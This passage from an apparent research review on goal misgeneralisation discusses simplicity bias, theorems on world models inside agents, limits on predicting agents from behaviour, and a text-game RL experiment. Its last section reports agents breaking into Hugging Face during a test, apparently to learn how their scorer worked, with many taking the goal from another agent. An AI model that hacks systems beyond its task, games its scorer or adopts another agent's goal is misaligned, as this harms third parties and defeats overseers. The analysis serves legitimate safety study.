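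One of his open problems shows how far the mathematics is from predicting goal misgeneralisation. In a one-dimensional version of CoinRun, a network with one hidden layer learns to imitate perfect play, with the coin in a random place in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training episodes. The problem is to find how often the trained network runs to the right when it should go to the coin. For a linear policy, a theorem gives the answer, which depends on how the designers encode the input and not on the random starting parameters. No one has an answer for a network with even two hidden units, at any value of $\varepsilon$.

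### Simple functions, simple weights and simple goals

These results measure different things, so they do not support the inference from "networks prefer simple functions" to "agents learn simple goals". That inference is common in arguments about goal misgeneralisation.

Mingard and colleagues measured patterns in a list of outputs. Buzaglo and colleagues counted the weights that a function fixes, and the learning coefficient measures the volume around a solution. The universal prior is based on the number of bits in the shortest program. These measures of complexity can give different results. A short program prints the first million binary digits of $\pi$, but the digits contain no repetition that Lempel-Ziv compression can use. A network with the measured bias would treat this string as very complex, but AIXI would treat it as simple.

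A simple goal can require complicated behaviour. "Checkmate the opponent" takes few words, but a table of the best move in every position would be enormous and hard to compress. A network that maps positions directly to moves might learn a few crude habits more easily than the behaviour the goal requires. In CoinRun, "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" are about equally short as goals, but the second is a much simpler function from pictures to button presses because it gives almost the same output for every picture. A preference for simple functions would explain the agent's behaviour without any preference among goals.

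A planner's reward model is a function from states to predicted rewards, and designers train it on labelled examples, much as Mingard and colleagues trained their networks. So their result applies more directly to whether a reward model learns the lamp or the shelf than to whether CoinRun agents learn to find coins. Because a planner finds its actions by search, a very simple reward model can produce elaborate behaviour. The simplicity bias that gives a direct policy crude habits might therefore lead a planner to pursue a crude target with great skill. Mingard and colleagues tested only classifiers, so extending their result to planners is an extrapolation.

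Researchers also disagree about whether a preference for simplicity is good. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* (2023) accepts it as a general rule but recommends the opposite for hard problems. Engineers have struggled with computer vision for decades, so a trivial solution that appears to work probably relies on some superficial feature of the dataset. To detect such shortcuts, the paper trains a network too small to solve the real task. If the network does well anyway, the dataset probably contains a shortcut. Designers could apply the same test to rewards by training a tiny reward model. The test would detect the lamp if the lamp is easy to see, but it would miss a shortcut that only a large network can find.

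### World models in agents that nobody gave one

Most agents in the experiments on goal misgeneralisation learned a policy directly. Theory about planning would still be relevant to such agents if their policies contained world models. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that some policies must contain them.

They consider an agent that receives a goal as input. A goal may have several parts that the agent must achieve in order, such as fetching a tool, opening a panel and replacing a fuse. It may also offer a choice between two such sequences. The number of parts is the goal's depth. The agent is competent to depth $n$ with failure rate $\delta$ if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

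Suppose that the true probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$ is $P$. Theorem 1 shows that an observer can calculate an estimate $\hat P$ from the agent's policy alone, with an error of at most

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method is to offer the agent choices. Suppose a gripper picks up a parcel with probability 0.7, and the agent must commit in advance to one of two goals for 100 attempts: "at most $k$ successes" or "more than $k$ successes". A perfect agent chooses "more than $k$" while $k$ is below 70 and switches at 70. From the switch, an observer can infer the probability that the agent's choices depend on without looking inside the agent.

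For $P = 0.5$, $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.075. The bound is about the same for an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals with 1,001 parts. An agent therefore cannot pursue long goals even moderately well without accurate information about the environment. Richens and colleagues also recovered models from trained agents, and the average error fell with goal depth roughly as the theorem predicts, even when the agents were much less reliable than the theorem requires.

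#### The conditions

The theorem assumes a finite, fully observable world with fixed rules, in which every state can be reached from every other. This last condition excludes traps, such as the door that locks behind the robot, where a wrong model is most dangerous. The bound is also weak for rare events, so a competent agent may have learned almost nothing about an accident that happens once in 1,000 attempts. If $P = 0.001$, $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error can be as large as 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself.

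Agents that optimise only for the next step are an exception. The agent in Theorem 2 performs perfectly on every goal it must reach immediately after its first action. It only has to know which action is most likely to succeed, and its policy gives no useful bound on any transition probability. BoMAI, a boxed agent that its designers call myopic, is not an example because its episodes last many steps.

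The theorem does not cover the CoinRun agents either. They trained on a single reward and never took a goal as an input, so their success does not show that they had learned a general model of the game. A language-model agent that carries out many kinds of instructions is closer to what the theorem describes, but real computer systems are not fully visible and their rules change.

Even where it applies, the theorem shows only that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct a world model. It does not show how the agent represents that model, or whether it represents it at all, as Levine points out about a related theorem. The reconstructed model also contains no reward, because the observer chose the goals, so it cannot show whether a robot has learned to value the lamp or the shelf.

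### What behaviour leaves open after a change

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows how little an observer can learn about what an agent will do in a changed environment, even under assumptions that favour the observer. It assumes that the agent's world model correctly predicts the effect of every decision in the original environment, that the agent always takes the decision that is best according to this model, and that the observer knows what the agent is trying to maximise.

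In Bellot and colleagues' example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, for patients whose blood pressure also affects the outcome. Two fifths of these patients have the better blood pressure. The system then chooses treatments for other patients, who all take a second drug that gives them the better blood pressure. Two causal models make exactly the same predictions about the original patients. The table gives the share of patients with a good outcome.

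| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original patients, both models | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Patients on the second drug, first model | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Patients on the second drug, second model | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |

The original data show how each treatment works for people who already have the better blood pressure, but not how it would work for the other three fifths if a drug improved theirs. The two models make different predictions for that case. An observer cannot tell which model the system has learned by watching it treat the original patients, however long they watch.

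Theorem 1 of the paper tells the observer when a decision can be ruled out. In this simple case, treatment 1 is certain to look better to the system if

$$P_1(z, \text{good}) + P_0(z, \text{bad}) > 1$$

where $P_1(z, \text{good})$ is the share of all patients who have the better blood pressure and do well on treatment 1, and $P_0(z, \text{bad})$ is the share who have it and do badly on treatment 0. Here the sum is $0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6$, so the test fails. If 90 per cent of the original patients had the better blood pressure, and treatment 1 helped 80 per cent of them while treatment 0 failed 70 per cent, the sum would be $0.72 + 0.63 = 1.35$. The observer could then be sure that the system would choose treatment 1. Prediction works when the new situation was already common in the old one, which is of little use for the unprecedented situations that designers worry about most.

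This does not contradict the work of Richens and colleagues, whose observer can set the agent any goal in a fully visible world that never changes. The observer of the medical system sees it pursue one goal in a world with hidden causes, and then someone intervenes in that world. Levine describes an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt that connects the two cases. If an agent keeps choosing well while experimenters who know its goal change one part of its environment after another, its choices reveal a causal model. So to predict how an agent will behave after changes, an observer needs to have seen it respond to changes, which for the parcel-carrying robot means moving the lamp.

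In practice the observer often does not know the goal either. Levine cites a proof that the same behaviour fits many combinations of a model and a goal. A robot that takes parcels to the lamp may value the lamp, or it may value the shelf and believe that the shelf is always under the lamp. It would make the same deliveries in both cases, but correcting its belief about the shelf would change where it goes only if it valued the shelf.

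### A network whose prior is known

Researchers who study a large language model do not know how strongly its training data favoured one belief over another. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues avoided this problem in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) by writing all the training data themselves.

Their agents play short text games in which an obstacle, such as a locked chest, blocks the exit. Two tools lie next to it, for example a key and a hammer. Normally the key works four times in five and the hammer does nothing. In a changed world the key never works and the hammer does. Either way, a failure produces the same word, "nothing". If a chest has changed with probability $\nu$, then after $k$ failures of the key the correct belief that it has changed is

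$$\pi(k) = \frac{\nu}{\nu + (1-\nu)\,0.2^k}$$

For $\nu = 0.05$ this gives 21 per cent after one failure and 57 per cent after two. If only one more attempt is possible, the hammer is the better choice once the belief exceeds about 44 per cent, so an ideal player tries the key twice and then picks up the hammer.

Each set of training data contained 9 million games. In the main sets, a scripted Bayesian player played every game. It switched to the hammer with probability $\pi(k)$ rather than always making the better bet. The researchers trained small language models, most with 10.7 million parameters, from scratch on these games. They then trained the models further by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for leaving the room in time.

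| Chance that a chest has changed | Failures so far | Correct belief | Probability of the hammer before RL | Probability of the hammer after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 21% | 22% | 10% |
| 5% | 2 | 57% | 56% | 77% |
| 30% | 1 | 68% | 67% | 84% |

Before reinforcement learning, the models acted much like a sampling agent, choosing each tool about as often as a Bayesian would expect it to be the right one. Afterwards they acted more like the averaging agent, which always chooses the tool with the higher expected reward. Training closed 74 to 95 per cent of the gap in reward between the original model and the best possible policy. However, the models behaved like sampling agents at first because they imitated a player who did, so the experiment does not show that networks become Bayesian by themselves. A model that had seen a rule in only 900 games also updated less after each failure,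 although one might expect a learner with a weaker prior to update more.

#### When the right action is rare

In other datasets, the Bayesian player played between 0.01 and 10 per cent of the games, and a late player, who kept using the key until it had failed four times, played the rest. When the Bayesian player's share was 10 per cent, the hammer appeared in about 1 of every 23 decisions after two failures, and nine of ten runs with small groups of attempts learned to switch at the right time. When the hammer appeared in at most 1 of every 232 of these decisions, none of 90 runs learned to do so. In those 90 runs, reinforcement learning reduced the small probability that the model had given to the hammer by between a quarter and a half.

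The late player also eventually uses the hammer successfully, so these datasets still show what opens a changed chest. A planner that had learned an accurate world model from them could work out that it should switch after two failures, even if it had never seen anyone do so. The trained policies did not. We cannot tell whether they failed to learn that the hammer opens changed chests or failed to use that knowledge, because the researchers did not test what the models would predict if someone else used the hammer. In either case, the mistake is not goal misgeneralisation, since the agent still tries to open the chest.

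The training method explains much of this. The model attempts each problem several times, and training reinforces the attempts that did better than the group's average. The model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues therefore calculated, before training, how many groups could be expected to contain at least one attempt that wins with the hammer. A run had a one in ten chance of learning to switch with about 10 such groups, an even chance with about 35, and a nine in ten chance with about 80.

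This explains why large groups did badly. A standard run makes 102,400 attempts, which covers 400 problems in groups of 256. If 5 per cent of the chests have changed, only about 20 of those groups can teach the model to use the hammer. One of ten such runs succeeded. In groups of 4, the same number of attempts covers 25,600 problems, including about 1,280 changed chests, and nine of ten runs succeeded. When the researchers showed the 400 problems eight times each, all ten runs succeeded. With four or eight times the usual budget, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch even when the hammer had appeared in only 1 of 232 decisions, compared with the 15.1 predicted from the count.

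Learning was nearly all or nothing. Of 210 runs at different levels of rarity, 138 did not learn to switch tools for any of the nine tested obstacles, 53 learned to switch for all nine, and 19 learned to switch for some. In one run, the model's probability of using the alternative tool for a particular obstacle rose by 93 percentage points, although it never tried that tool on that obstacle during reinforcement learning. The model seems to have learned one general rule, "if the usual tool fails, try the other", instead of nine separate exceptions. A learner that favours short descriptions would do the same, but so would any network that uses shared internal mechanisms for the nine cases. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues suspect shared mechanisms but have not examined the models' internals.

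An idealised agent works out its actions from a prior over worlds, whereas these networks have something closer to a prior over actions. Reinforcement learning can overcome that prior only if the right action happens often enough to earn rewards. A policy may therefore stick to a familiar routine without believing, as an agent with a dogmatic prior would, that the alternatives are dangerous.

The prediction held in 910 further runs with twelve changes to the training recipe and models of up to 85 million parameters, although the number of groups needed varied. These models are still small, and their world is artificial. Every rule in that world has the same form, so the experiment does not test whether networks are biased towards shorter rules. In a preliminary test, OLMo-3-7B, a language model trained on ordinary text, switched more slowly where its prior was stronger, but it could not play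 whole games reliably enough for the full experiment.

### An attack that seemed to be about the score

Language-model agents have also done harmful things outside controlled experiments. In July 2026, agents OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

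We might expect this from an agent with a proximal model, in which reward depends on the signal that finally arrives. If the score is what counts, information about how the scorer calculates it is valuable. The behaviour also roughly resembles the tests that Cohen and colleagues expect their agent to run.

Other explanations fit equally well. An agent that is trying only to complete its task may study the scorer because the instructions are unclear and the scorer defines what counts as complete. An agent may also inspect tests out of habit, because doing so helped it earn rewards in training, without predicting any reward now. Most of the agents may not have come up with the goal themselves. According to Levine, hundreds of them adopted the goal of hacking the site from another AI agent, which looks more like following an instruction than planning to obtain a reward.

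Bellot and colleagues explain why one incident cannot decide between these explanations. The agents' actions are consistent with several models and several goals, and nobody varied the situation to separate them. In a controlled test, researchers could offer similar agents a way to raise their score that plainly leaves the task undone, and tell some of them that the score will be discarded. An agent that cares about the task should refuse in both cases. One that plans for the score should accept only when the score counts, and one that acts from habit might accept either way.

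The investigators could read the agents' written reasoning as well as observe their actions. The reasoning is useful evidence of what an agent was trying to do, but a sentence such as "find out how the scorer works" could come from any of the three kinds of agent. Levine adds that newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down, which would leave later investigators with less of this evidence.
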